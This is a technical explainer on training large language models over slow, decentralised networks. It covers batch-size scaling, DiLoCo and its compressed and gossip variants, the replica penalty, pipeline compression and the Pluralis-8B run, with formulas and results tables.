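The useful batch size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the usual form of Adam, with Muon and SOAP. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while the other two stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. In one comparison, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained on 3 trillion tokens, Muon with batches of 75 million tokens did about as well on test questions as AdamW with batches of 25 million. If nodes can use batches three times larger, they need only a third as many exchanges to train on the same number of tokens.

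In the small models tested in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the SOAP optimiser did best with small batches and Shampoo, an older relative, did best with the largest. Raising the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens increased the loss, but keeping small-batch updates in just 768 of about 85 million directions removed 35 to 60 per cent of the increase. Nodes may therefore need to exchange only a tiny part of each update frequently, although finding that part in a large model would take extra calculation.

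Mixtures of experts may tolerate larger batches too. If each token goes through 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3 per cent of the batch. Khona and colleagues therefore expect large batches to cause trouble mainly in the parts of the model that every token uses. DeepSeek-V3's batches were four times the size of Llama 3 405B's. This offsets some of its 18-fold disadvantage, but its traffic is still more than four times heavier per unit of computation.

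### Growth puts more strain on the links

Model size cancels out only while the hardware stays the same. In practice, developers add hardware as models grow so that training doesn't take years. In an example from Epoch AI, a compute-optimal model that doubles in size needs four times the compute, and so four times the hardware to finish in the same time. If the best batch size grows as D^0.3, the calculation time per step falls by a factor of 1.6 while the exchange time doubles, so the ratio of exchange time to calculation time rises about 3.2-fold.

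The same reasoning gives the connection speed that a dense run of length T needs for each copy of the model:

W = bC/(3BT).

At the frontier, C has grown 5x a year and T about 1.4x. If developers follow the compute-optimal rule, the number of tokens, D, grows 2.2x a year, and a batch size proportional to √D grows 1.5x. The required speed then rises 2.4x a year, or about 80-fold in five years. If batch size instead scales as D^0.28 or D^0.69, the required speed rises 2.9x or 2.1x a year, respectively. If runs stop getting longer, the central estimate rises from 2.4x to 3.3x a year. These rates are for dense models, and a shift to sparser ones would raise them.

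Over-training a half-sized model reduces total traffic by about a fifth. The model needs about 2.5 times as many tokens, but the extra tokens also raise the critical batch size by a factor of about 1.6. It therefore takes only 1.6 times as many steps, with gradients half as large. Bergsma and colleagues found a related advantage in large-batch experiments, where models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, using less compute and less time.

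### Single clusters have limits too

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficient three-month training runs in one cluster of H100s are limited to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 40 times the compute used for Grok 4. They count a run as efficient if its chips keep at least 80 per cent of the utilisation that a single chip could sustain on its own.

The cause is the way chips divide up matrix multiplications. The arithmetic in a block grows with the product of its three dimensions, two of which come from the width of the model and one from the number of tokens, while the data moved grows only with the areas of the block's faces. Halving every dimension cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each operation requires twice as much data movement. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, and needs blocks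 of about 900 on each side to avoid waiting for data. A larger run needs more chips to finish in the same three months, and each chip gets a smaller block unless the batch or the width of the model grows enough.

Faster chips can lower this limit. It is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, than for the H100, because arithmetic speed improved more between the two chips than their connections did.

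A run can go past this point if its owner accepts wasted hardware, but delay sets a harder limit. Suppose the model has n layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least τ seconds however many chips share it. One step then takes at least 4nτ. A compute-optimal run has 20N/B steps, and all of them have to fit into the time T:

N ≤ TB/(80nτ).

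Epoch AI assumes three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of nine microseconds. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simplified version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, they rise with the square of the batch size and of the training time, and fall with the square of the number of layers. Quadrupling the batch from 4 million tokens to the 16 million used for Llama 3 405B raises the limits 16-fold, and doubling the length of the run raises them fourfold. Connecting every H100 at the speed of the links inside a server would raise the efficiency limit to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and NVIDIA's newer 72-chip groups are a step in that direction. The limits may be lower in practice because the model ignores hardware failures, and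 over-trained models would reach them sooner because they are smaller and take more steps.

The growth of the batch size matters most. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP assumes that the batch grows as C^(1/6), or D^(1/3) for compute-optimal models. Both Zhang and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues measured faster growth. With Zhang and colleagues' rate, Epoch AI finds efficiency starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With the still faster growth reported by DeepSeek, the figure is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

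The original estimate therefore looks too low, and the largest runs could probably exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP without a sharp loss of efficiency. This assumes that large batches work as well at that scale as they have in experiments. Khona and colleagues tested them in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 400,000 times smaller than 2 × 10²⁸.

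## How can nodes communicate less and still train one model?

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, cuts traffic by having replicas exchange updates less often. Later methods also make each update smaller.

### DiLoCo step by step

All M replicas start a round with the same parameters, θ. Each replica then trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data, usually with AdamW, and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ. The difference is called the pseudo-gradient:

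Δₘ = θ − θₘ

It has one entry per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, and the replicas average it in the same way:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M)/M

The outer step uses this average to update the shared parameters. Most versions use Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of past pseudo-gradients:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here η is the outer learning rate and μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly old pseudo-gradients lose influence. Every replica copies the new θ and starts the next round. Adam's running averages stay on the replica that computed them, so they add no network traffic.

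If μ is 0 and η is 1, the outer step averages the replicas' parameters. Momentum makes the step larger in directions where Δ is consistent from round to round. If μ were 0.9 and Δ were the same in every round, v would settle at 10Δ and each outer step would move the parameters by 10ηΔ.

A round of DiLoCo with H inner steps involves as much traffic as a single step of data parallelism, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI notes that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of performance. The loss occurs because the replicas drift apart while they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that their averaged pseudo-gradient is then less close to the update that tightly synchronised training would have made.

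### How long can replicas train alone?

Charles and colleagues tried intervals of 1 to 300 inner steps between exchanges. Exchanging after every step gave the worst loss. At longer intervals, loss rose slowly as the interval grew, and it rose less for larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas and the interval but hardly at all on model size, so developers can set it using small models.

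In their simulation of connection speeds, DiLoCo needed far less than data parallelism for each site to spend half its time calculating:

| Model | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, H = 10 | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 billion parameters | 105 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 127 Gbit/s | 19 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 0.7 Gbit/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 324 Gbit/s | 49 Gbit/s | 4.3 Gbit/s | 1.7 Gbit/s |

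With 300 inner steps, training DeepSeek-V3 would need 1.7 gigabits per second. That is 28 times a typical home upload speed, though an enterprise connection can provide it. The chips would still sit idle half the time. Keeping them busy 95 per cent of the time would take 28 gigabits per second.

The interval does not have to stay fixed. Updates usually shrink towards the end of training, so replicas can work alone for longer without drifting far apart. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, built a controller that adjusts the interval by measuring how large the replicas' changes are and how well they agree. The measure of agreement is

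A = M‖Δ‖²/(average of ‖Δₘ‖²),

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. A equals M if all the replicas made the same change, and is about 1 if their changes had nothing in common. When drift and agreement look normal, the controller tries a longer interval, and when they deteriorate, it shortens the interval.

In a run with 215 million parameters and eight replicas, AutoLoCo made 73 exchanges and reached a loss of 2.784. DiLoCo, with a fixed interval of 500 steps, made 100 exchanges and reached 2.802. Data parallelism reached 2.723, so most of the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism remained. In a smaller test with four replicas, varying the interval alone gave a slightly higher loss than DiLoCo. The loss improved only when the researchers also adjusted the outer momentum and learning rate to suit the length of each round.

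AutoLoCo did better when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. With eight replicas, its test loss was 0.877, compared with 0.911 for DiLoCo and 0.875 for data parallelism. It needed 49 exchanges, about a quarter fewer than DiLoCo's 65. Compressing each exchange can reduce communication far more.

### Sending while training continues

In standard DiLoCo, replicas stop training at the end of each round while they exchange updates. Computing and communicating at the same time can at most double the speed, and only if the two take equally long.

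Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the parameters into groups and exchanges the groups at different times. This spreads the same amount of data more evenly over time, so a slower connection is enough. The replicas keep training while a group's average is being sent. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs 100 times less bandwidth than plain data parallelism.

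Each replica's parameters have changed by the time the average arrives. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACCO* that this limits Streaming DiLoCo in practice to an overlap of a few steps. The method's developers reported negligible harm with overlaps of up to five steps.

Two other variants overlap the exchange with a whole round of training. Delayed DiLoCo applies each average one round late. Eager DiLoCo does the same but replaces the replica's own old contribution with its newest one:

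Δ̂ₘ = (newest Δₘ + old pseudo-gradients of the other replicas)/M

This makes the update fresher, but each replica now applies a different update, so they drift apart. LACCO avoids this drift by keeping two versions of the model and training them in turn. While the replicas train one version, they exchange the pseudo-gradient of the other, and all of them apply the same averaged update.

Kopyshevskiy and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 134 million parameters, using 30 inner steps:

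| Method | Loss with 4 replicas | Loss with 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, which waits for each exchange | 2.961 | 3.143 |
| LACCO | 2.988 | 3.154 |
| Eager DiLoCo | 3.020 | 3.445 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 3.117 | 3.353 |

With 500 million parameters and four replicas, LACCO almost matched DiLoCo, at 2.561 against 2.557. Over links of 0.5 gigabits per second, it cut the time per round from 101 seconds to 54, close to the largest possible gain. At 5 gigabits per second it saved only 7 per cent, because the exchange was already short. LACCO has to store a second set of parameters and optimiser averages, but most of this can be kept in the computer's ordinary memory while the chip works on the other version.

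### Sending fewer bits

Rounding each entry of the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and rounding to 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Some researchers have used a single bit per entry, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown this to work at scale.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, goes further by sending only the largest changes. It divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 entries and picks the 64 largest in each, ignoring their signs. For each of these it sends a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position, since 12 bits can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 places. A chunk therefore takes

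64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, a saving of about 146 times. Most of the 896 bits describe positions. In theory, a cleverer code could bring each position down to 7.36 bits and the saving to almost 220 times, but Lidin and colleagues found that such codes took too much extra work.

Throwing away 98 per cent of the entries in every round would badly distort training, so each replica keeps what it did not send in a buffer, e, and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called error feedback:

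a = βe + Δₘ

s = the 64 largest entries of a in each chunk, rounded to 2 bits

e ← a − s

Each replica sends s. The replicas then average the values they receive and subtract the result from θ. The method uses no outer momentum because the buffer already carries information from one round to the next.

Suppose an entry changes by 0.01 every round, but only changes above 0.1 make the top 64. With β at 0.95, the value Lidin and colleagues used, the buffered change passes 0.1 in the 14th round and the replica sends it. An entry that changed by less than 0.005 a round would never reach the threshold, because the buffer loses 5% of its value each round. Error feedback therefore only approximately preserves information when β is below 1, although Lidin and colleagues describe it as avoiding any loss.

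The saving is large enough to make home-like upload speeds usable for a large model. For 72 billion parameters and an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, one exchange would take:

| Format | Data each node sends | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 576 gigabytes | 11.6 hours |
| 8-bit numbers | 144 gigabytes | 2.9 hours |
| 4-bit numbers | 72 gigabytes | 1.5 hours |
| SparseLoCo | 2 gigabytes | 2.4 minutes |

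The first three rows include two copies of the pseudo-gradient, as ordinary averaging requires. SparseLoCo nodes upload only one copy, but each must download the contributions of all the others. With 20 contributions, each node downloads just under 40 gigabytes per round. Downloads grow with the number of nodes, and at around 290 nodes, each node would receive as much data as in an ordinary 32-bit exchange. The method therefore suits a few dozen well-equipped nodes much better than thousands of small ones.

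### The price of more replicas

Skipping exchanges has a cost that depends on how many replicas take part. Charles and colleagues measured it in models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using 30 inner steps and 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the settings separately for each size up to 2.4 billion parameters, and used scaling laws to predict good settings for the two largest models. The table gives the loss with data parallelism, then how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it:

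| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | DiLoCo, M = 1 | DiLoCo, M = 2 | DiLoCo, M = 4 | DiLoCo, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
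| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo slightly outperforms data parallelism even with a single replica, where there is no communication between replicas, because the occasional outer step with momentum itself improves training. Each doubling of the number of replicas usually raises the loss. The pattern was much the same in runs with up to four replicas that trained on 4 and 16 times as many tokens.

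The percentages look small, but they matter because loss falls so slowly with compute. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to the tuned results:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

To reach the same loss with M replicas as with one, N has to grow enough to cancel the last factor:

N_M/N₁ = M^(0.0116/0.0985) = M^0.118

Tokens grow in proportion to parameters here, so compute grows as the square of the parameter count N, or as M^0.236 for M replicas. Eight replicas therefore need about 1.6 times the compute of one, and 10,000 need about 9 times. Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that eight nodes need 1.5 times the compute, and extends this to 6 times for 10,000. Both estimates assume that each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies compute by a constant factor, so the gap between 6 and 9 comes entirely from whether that factor is 1.5 or about 1.6.

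The formula rests on runs with at most eight replicas. If it held for any number, adding nodes would always be worthwhile. Doubling the replicas would double the available compute and raise the compute required by 18 per cent, for a net gain of 70 per cent. Ten thousand nodes, 1,250 times the largest number tested, would do about 1,100 times the useful work of one.

### Does the penalty disappear in larger models?

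The formula also predicts that eight replicas will have a 2.4 per cent higher loss than one at every model size, but the measured gap shrank as models grew, from 4.0 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.5 per cent at 2.4 billion. By the formula's slope, eight replicas would need about 2.2 times as much compute as one to reach the same loss at the smaller size, and about 1.3 times as much at the larger.

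Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each number of replicas, which lets the penalty change with size:

Data parallelism: L = 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

Four replicas: L = 19.762 × N^(−0.0992)

The second line falls slightly faster, so the two eventually cross:

N = (19.762/18.129)^(1/0.0039) ≈ 4 billion parameters.

Four replicas should beat data parallelism above that size, by about 0.35 per cent at 10 billion parameters. In the actual 10-billion-parameter run, they were 0.29 per cent behind. They had trailed by 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.27 per cent at 4 billion, so the gap had stopped shrinking. The fits were more accurate for two replicas, which they predicted would overtake data parallelism at around 2.5 billion parameters. Two replicas were ahead at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion.

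The failure with four replicas is not conclusive either. At 10 billion parameters, the fitted line for data parallelism predicts a loss of 2.02, but the measured loss was 2.09. That error, more than 3 per cent, is about ten times the difference the fits were supposed to predict. Settings also affect the result, since two ways of choosing them for a single replica gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086, a larger difference than the one between four replicas and data parallelism. The penalty clearly shrinks with model size among small models, but the evidence that it disappears in large ones is weak for more than two replicas.

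### Beyond eight replicas

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 512 million parameters on up to 96 replicas, with 30 inner steps. They found that the penalty depends heavily on the inner optimiser. The optimisers they tested included SPlus, a relative of SOAP that rotates each update into new coordinates and keeps only the sign of each entry.

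| Inner optimiser | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase from data parallelism to 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2% |

The result for AdamW is much worse than the scaling law predicts. Charles and colleagues also used AdamW, and their joint formula predicts that 96 replicas raise the loss by 5 per cent and need 2.9 times the compute. By the same slope, the observed 12 per cent increase corresponds to roughly 10 times the compute. Going from 64 to 96 replicas multiplied the compute required by about 1.7 but added only 50 per cent more hardware, so the extra replicas would have slowed the run down. The conversion is rough, because the two teams used different data and Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, but the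 result is still a good reason to distrust the figure of 9 times the compute for 10,000 replicas with AdamW.

By contrast, SPlus's loss rose by 2 per cent, which corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute. With 96 replicas, it came within 1 per cent of ordinary data parallelism with AdamW. Its penalty was small partly because it started from a weaker baseline, as SOAP had a lower loss with up to 32 replicas. Larger models also reduced the penalty. With 64 replicas, AdamW's was 11 per cent at 178 million parameters and 9 per cent at 512 million.

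Drift between replicas from one exchange to the next is the usual explanation for the penalty, but it seems to cause the smaller part of it. Belilovsky and colleagues trained the 178-million-parameter model with 64 replicas that averaged their parameters after every step. With AdamW, the loss was 3.157, compared with 3.208 for 30 inner steps and 2.880 for data parallelism. About five-sixths of the penalty was therefore present even when the replicas had no chance to drift. This share is approximate because the two tests used different outer steps.

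The penalty that appears without drift comes from the order of averaging and optimising. Data parallelism averages the gradients before passing them through the optimiser, whereas DiLoCo passes each replica's gradient through its own optimiser and then averages the results. A replica with a small share of the batch has a noisy gradient, and AdamW's rescaling can leave that noise concentrated in a few directions, where averaging does not remove enough of it. SOAP and SPlus spread the noise more evenly. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) similarly concludes that, with a simpler optimiser and the same total batch, several replicas produce more noise than one.

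One cheap remedy is to lengthen the memory of Adam's running average of squared gradients as replicas are added, so that it always covers the same number of tokens. If β₂ is the share of the old average that survives each step, and R₀ is the number of replicas for which it was tuned, then

β₂(M) = β₂(R₀)^(R₀/M).

The AdamW results in the table already include this correction, so runs without it would probably do worse.

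This also shows why 10,000 separate replicas would be hard to use. The 96 replicas shared batches of about 2 million tokens, or 22,000 each. If 10,000 replicas shared a batch of 16 million tokens, the size used for Llama 3 405B, each would have 1,600 tokens per step, less than one passage in most of these experiments. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism, which would help. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas. If the law held up to 10,000 replicas, the best batch would be 23 times larger than with a single replica. The other solution is to spread each replica across a group of nodes, since the penalty depends on the number of replicas rather than the number of nodes.

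### Exchanging with a few neighbours

The methods described so far require every replica to take part in every average, so one slow connection delays them all. In gossip methods, each replica exchanges parameters with only a few others, chosen at random each round, and mixes theirs with its own. With one partner per round, the number of replicas an update has reached can at most double each round, so it takes at least five rounds to reach 32 replicas. There is no single shared model until the developers average all the copies at the end.

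*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combined gossip with DiLoCo's inner and outer steps in a method called GASLoC. On a model with 551 million parameters, using 30 inner steps and two partners per round, GASLoC matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64 with eight replicas. With 16 replicas, its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.67 for DiLoCo. On a smaller model with 32 replicas, the losses were 3.62 for GASLoC and 3.53 for DiLoCo. Exchanging with fewer partners therefore adds its own penalty, which also grows with the number of replicas.

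With two partners, each GASLoC replica sends two full copies of the model per round, slightly more than it would send in an efficient average over all replicas. GASLoC's advantage is that it avoids delays. In a simulation of eight nodes with links of 1 gigabit per second, one node's link was then cut to a tenth of that speed. With one partner per round, the slow node did 15 inner steps instead of 30 and used the time it saved to communicate, so the other nodes did not have to wait. GASLoC reached a given loss well before DiLoCo did.

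*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), a later method from an overlapping group, reduces the data sent in gossip by using SparseLoCo's selection of the largest changes. SparseLoCo can send the changes themselves because all its replicas start each round from the same parameters. Gossip replicas start from different parameters, so a change that suits the sender may not suit the receiver. SPICE therefore sends the new values of the selected parameters, corrected by error feedback, and any partner can use these values without the sender's history.

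Smaller messages let each replica contact many more partners. In most tests of SPICE, each replica sent about 3 per cent of its parameters to half of the replicas. In simulations with a 134-million-parameter model, SPICE's loss rose from 3.19 with eight replicas to 3.23 with 128, while data parallelism reached 3.17. The loss for dense gossip with two partners rose from 3.19 to 3.37 over the same range. With a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and eight replicas, SPICE came within 0.3 per cent of data parallelism's loss and sent a seventh as many parameter values.

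These results look far better than DiLoCo's at similar numbers of replicas, but SPICE exchanges data after every step. With 128 replicas, each one sends 3.125 per cent of the model to 64 partners, a total of two full copies per step. That matches data parallelism and is about 30 times DiLoCo's traffic with 30 inner steps, even before counting the positions. With eight replicas, each sends an eighth of the model per step, roughly twice DiLoCo's traffic. SPICE has so far avoided most of the replica penalty by communicating more, and the published tests do not show how it would perform with long intervals between exchanges.

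SPICE's clearest advantage for internet training is that it copes well with unreliable links. A test on real hardware divided eight replicas into three groups and limited each connection between the two larger groups to 100 megabits per second for five minutes. During that time, data parallelism failed to complete most of its updates. SPICE kept about two-thirds of its normal speed, or 86 per cent when replicas stopped waiting for late messages after a fixed deadline.

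## How can nodes too small for the whole model take part?

DiLoCo and similar methods require each node, or tightly connected group of chips, to hold a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters by itself. Smaller nodes can still take part by dividing one model among them, with each node holding a few layers. They can also generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning while a central cluster does the training, since generating attempts takes much less memory than training.

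### A pipeline that survives departures

In an ordinary pipeline, the whole run stops if one machine leaves, and the other machines have to wait for the slowest one. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by assigning several interchangeable nodes to each stage. A routing program, which needs no graphics card, takes a small piece of the batch and sends it to one node in each stage in turn, choosing faster nodes more often. If a node doesn't respond, the program tries another in the same stage. New nodes copy their stage's current parameters from another node in that stage, and training continues as long as every stage has at least one working node.

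Nodes can also change stages. Every five minutes, a node from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, these moves kept throughput at 96 per cent of the best possible, compared with 83 per cent without them. By the final hour, the figures were 89 and 45 per cent.

The team then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time, each with one low-power T4 chip. The loss curve was much the same as in a conventional run on 128 A100s. The model had only 1 billion parameters, but it used each set of layer parameters 16 times, so it needed as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model. It therefore needed less communication relative to computation than an ordinary model of either size.

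### Why wider models need less bandwidth

A stage passes on one vector of d numbers per token, where d is the width of the model. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, so doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic per layer. For example, at two bytes per number, going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 raises the data per token from 8 to 16 kilobytes and the parameters per layer from about 200 million to 800 million.

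Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. The name comes from a simplified case in which the batch and every layer are n × n matrices, so the arithmetic grows as n³ and the data as n². They tested the idea on V100 chips with connections of 500 megabits per second, placing one layer on each chip:

| Model | Width | Time spent computing, no added delay | With a 100-millisecond round trip |
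|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 size | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

The same reasoning gives the upload speed a node needs. A stage with L layers performs about 6 × 12Ld² FLOP per token, and a node in the middle of the pipeline sends two vectors per token, one in each direction. With b bits per number and a sustained speed of F FLOP per second,

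W = 2bd × F/(72Ld²) = bF/(36Ld).

A card that sustains 100 trillion FLOP per second on four layers of width 5,120 would need 2.2 gigabits per second of bandwidth at 16 bits per number, about 37 times a typical home upload speed. The bandwidth needed rises in proportion to the chip's speed, so an H100 needs about eight times as much as the V100s in the test. Wider models help, but a pipeline over home connections also needs much smaller messages.

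### Compressing the signals a hundredfold

Intermediate results are harder to compress than gradients. When many replicas average their gradients, the errors can partly cancel, but an error in one stage's output passes into the next stage and can grow from layer to layer. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found that standard methods, such as sending only the largest entries, failed to train a model at 100-fold compression. They instead changed the model so that the signals passed between stages could be compressed without loss.

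Their method uses the fact that each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total. For one token, the vector after l layers is

x = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer l),

where x₀ depends only on the token and its position. Each output comes from multiplying by an output matrix. Suppose that training restricts all these matrices so that their outputs lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, described by a d × k matrix U with orthonormal columns. Then x − x₀ lies in that subspace too, however many layers have contributed. The sender transmits only k numbers,

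z = (x − x₀)U,

and the receiver recovers the full vector:

x = zUᵀ + x₀.

The receiver can look up x₀ from the token. In practice, the lookup table has a fixed part and a trainable part, and the trainable part must also stay in the subspace. The backward pass uses the same compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues set k to 40 for models with a width of 4,096, a reduction of about 100 times.

With compression, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 64 L4 chips across four regions of the world, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It trained as fast as the same model on chips in one region, while an uncompressed run over the slow links was 13 times slower. In a separate test, a 640-million-parameter model trained with compression on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, slightly better than the 12.61 reached without compression. Perplexity is e raised to the loss,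 so lower is better.

### What the restriction costs

The method recovers x exactly, but its restriction limits what the model can learn. When k is 40, all the layers together can alter only 40 of the 4,096 dimensions of the running total. Two later papers, with some authors in common, found that the restriction substantially reduced model quality.

Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, combined the method with SparseLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, each divided into four stages. Loss rose from 2.73 to 2.84 at eightfold compression, or to 2.82 after tuning. At about 100-fold compression it rose to 2.96, an increase of 8.1 per cent. Based on the slope Charles and colleagues measured for models of this kind, offsetting that increase would take about five times the compute.

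In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 250 dimensions held 99 per cent of the signal between stages in an unrestricted model with a width of 1,024, once they had subtracted the tokens' own vectors. Fourfold compression would therefore lose little, but 100-fold compression goes well beyond the redundancy already present. When each boundary between stages learned its own subspace, the subspaces of distant stages were nearly perpendicular, so one shared subspace suits none of them well. At 16-fold compression, learned subspaces kept the loss within about 0.08 of an uncompressed model's, while a shared subspace did much worse.

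The results conflict partly because the training setups differ. Obeidi and colleagues let replicas train alone for 50 steps, so errors from the restriction can build up. They also found that the penalty shrinks when some replicas need no compression. With half the replicas in well-connected clusters and half spread over groups of small nodes, the increase at 100-fold compression fell from 8.1 to 7.4 per cent. But Janson and colleagues also saw a clear loss of quality when they compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the claim that 100-fold compression doesn't reduce quality looks too strong.

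Another approach is to train blocks of layers without sending signals between them. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block its own task of recovering the correct text from a noisy version, and join the blocks only when the model is used. Their best model had a loss of 1.359 per byte of text, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The test used only three blocks of four layers, so it is weak evidence of how independently trained blocks would compare in a model with 100 layers.

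### The Pluralis-8B run

The largest public test of a divided model is Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained with its Agora system between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters. An ordinary model of the same shape would have about 12 billion, but Pluralis-8B's restricted matrices need fewer. It trained on 500 billion tokens of educational web pages. Avraham and colleagues measured the total compute at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/1,200 of the compute for Llama 3 405B.

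Agora uses SWARM's routing and the compression method from Ramasinghe and colleagues. Without compression, a passage of 4,096 tokens would take up 671 megabits at each boundary, and sending it over a 200-megabit-per-second link would take more than three seconds. Compression reduces the size to about 7 megabits.

The nodes serving the same stage also have to keep their copies of it in agreement. Once a stage has processed enough text for a full batch, each node updates its copy using only its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the nodes average 5 per cent of their parameters, taking a different group each time, so every parameter is averaged once in 400 steps. The exchange runs in the background and can last several steps. To keep the progress it has made in the meantime, a node adds only the correction:

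θ ← θ + (average − θ_old)

Here θ_old is the value the node sent at the start. Because copies differ between averaging steps, the backward pass has to run on the same nodes as the forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, running it on other nodes left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

Contributors supplied 330 nodes over the run, with up to about 60 active at a time. RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards made up 55 per cent, workstation cards 23 per cent, and the L40S, a data-centre chip, 22 per cent. Each node needed at least 24 gigabytes of memory on its card, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Few gaming computers have close to that much memory, so many of these cards were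 probably in rented or professional servers.

Throughput stayed near 170,000 tokens per second apart from two brief drops, despite the 669 arrivals and 607 departures. But replacing a node took about seven hours at the run's usual speed, because a new node spent 400 steps taking in the others' averages and 100 more warming up its optimiser before its updates counted.

Network delay limited contributors more than bandwidth did. Nodes with the shortest delays processed 98 pieces of text a minute, and those with the longest processed 58. Some of that gap came from hardware, since the nodes with short delays also tended to have faster cards. Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference.

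Avraham and colleagues put Agora's efficiency at 63 per cent of that of a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. They measure efficiency as tokens processed for each trillion FLOP the chips could perform at peak speed, which came to 4.2 for Agora. By this measure, the network did the work of about 26 H100s. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because the company kept spare capacity in the middle stages in case nodes left.

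### Did it train as well as a cluster?

The loss reached 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A reference run on a dedicated cluster had a slightly lower loss over its 27,000 steps. When many contributors left at once near step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

The reference model used the same subspace compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable, unequal nodes, which was small. It does not measure any harm to the model from the two methods themselves. The final loss is also that of a partly trained model, because the learning-rate schedule was set for 154,900 steps and the rate was still more than 60 per cent of its peak when the run ended.

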